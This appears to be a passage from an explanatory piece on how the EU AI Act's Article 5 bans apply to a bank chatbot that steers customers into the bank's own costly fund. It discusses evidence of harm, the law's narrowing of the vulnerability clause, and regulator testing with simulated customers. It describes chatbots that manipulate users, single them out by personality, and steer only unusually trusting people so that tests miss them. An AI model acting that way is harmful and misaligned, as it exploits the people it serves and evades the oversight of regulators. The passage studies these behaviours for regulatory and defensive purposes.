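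Proving that she would otherwise have decided differently is harder still. Nobody can observe what she would have done after a neutral conversation, and she may sincerely say that the decision was her own. Comparing groups of customers partly solves this problem. Suppose 120 out of 1,000 customers buy the fund after talking to a neutral chatbot, and 300 out of 1,000 similar customers buy it after talking to the bank's chatbot. If the steering put nobody off, it caused 180 of the 300 purchases. But nobody can tell from the comparison which 180 buyers would otherwise have kept their money, so it is better evidence of an effect on the group than of harm to any one buyer. The article covers effects on groups too, so this evidence is more useful to a regulator than to a single customer seeking compensation.

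The harm must also be significant. If 10,000 customers each lose £150 in unnecessary fees, the bank gains £1.5 million, but it can argue that no customer suffered significant harm, or any harm at all if the fund happens to do well.

The second part of Article 5 bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, again with conditions about distorted behaviour and significant harm. Parliament's version would have included known or predicted personality traits, but the final law covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, chatbots learned to single out users by their character. A chatbot that did the same to real people might fall outside this part of the ban, and regulators would then have to rely on the first part.

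Regulators can test a bank's chatbot without waiting for complaints. They could send it thousands of simulated customers with different ages, incomes and plans, and count how often it recommends the bank's own fund when a cheaper one would suit them better. Like the engineers, they could ask the same question many times, which would reveal a pattern that no single customer could see. The test could still miss a chatbot that behaves well with nearly everyone and steers only a few unusually trusting people, unless the simulated customers included some like them.
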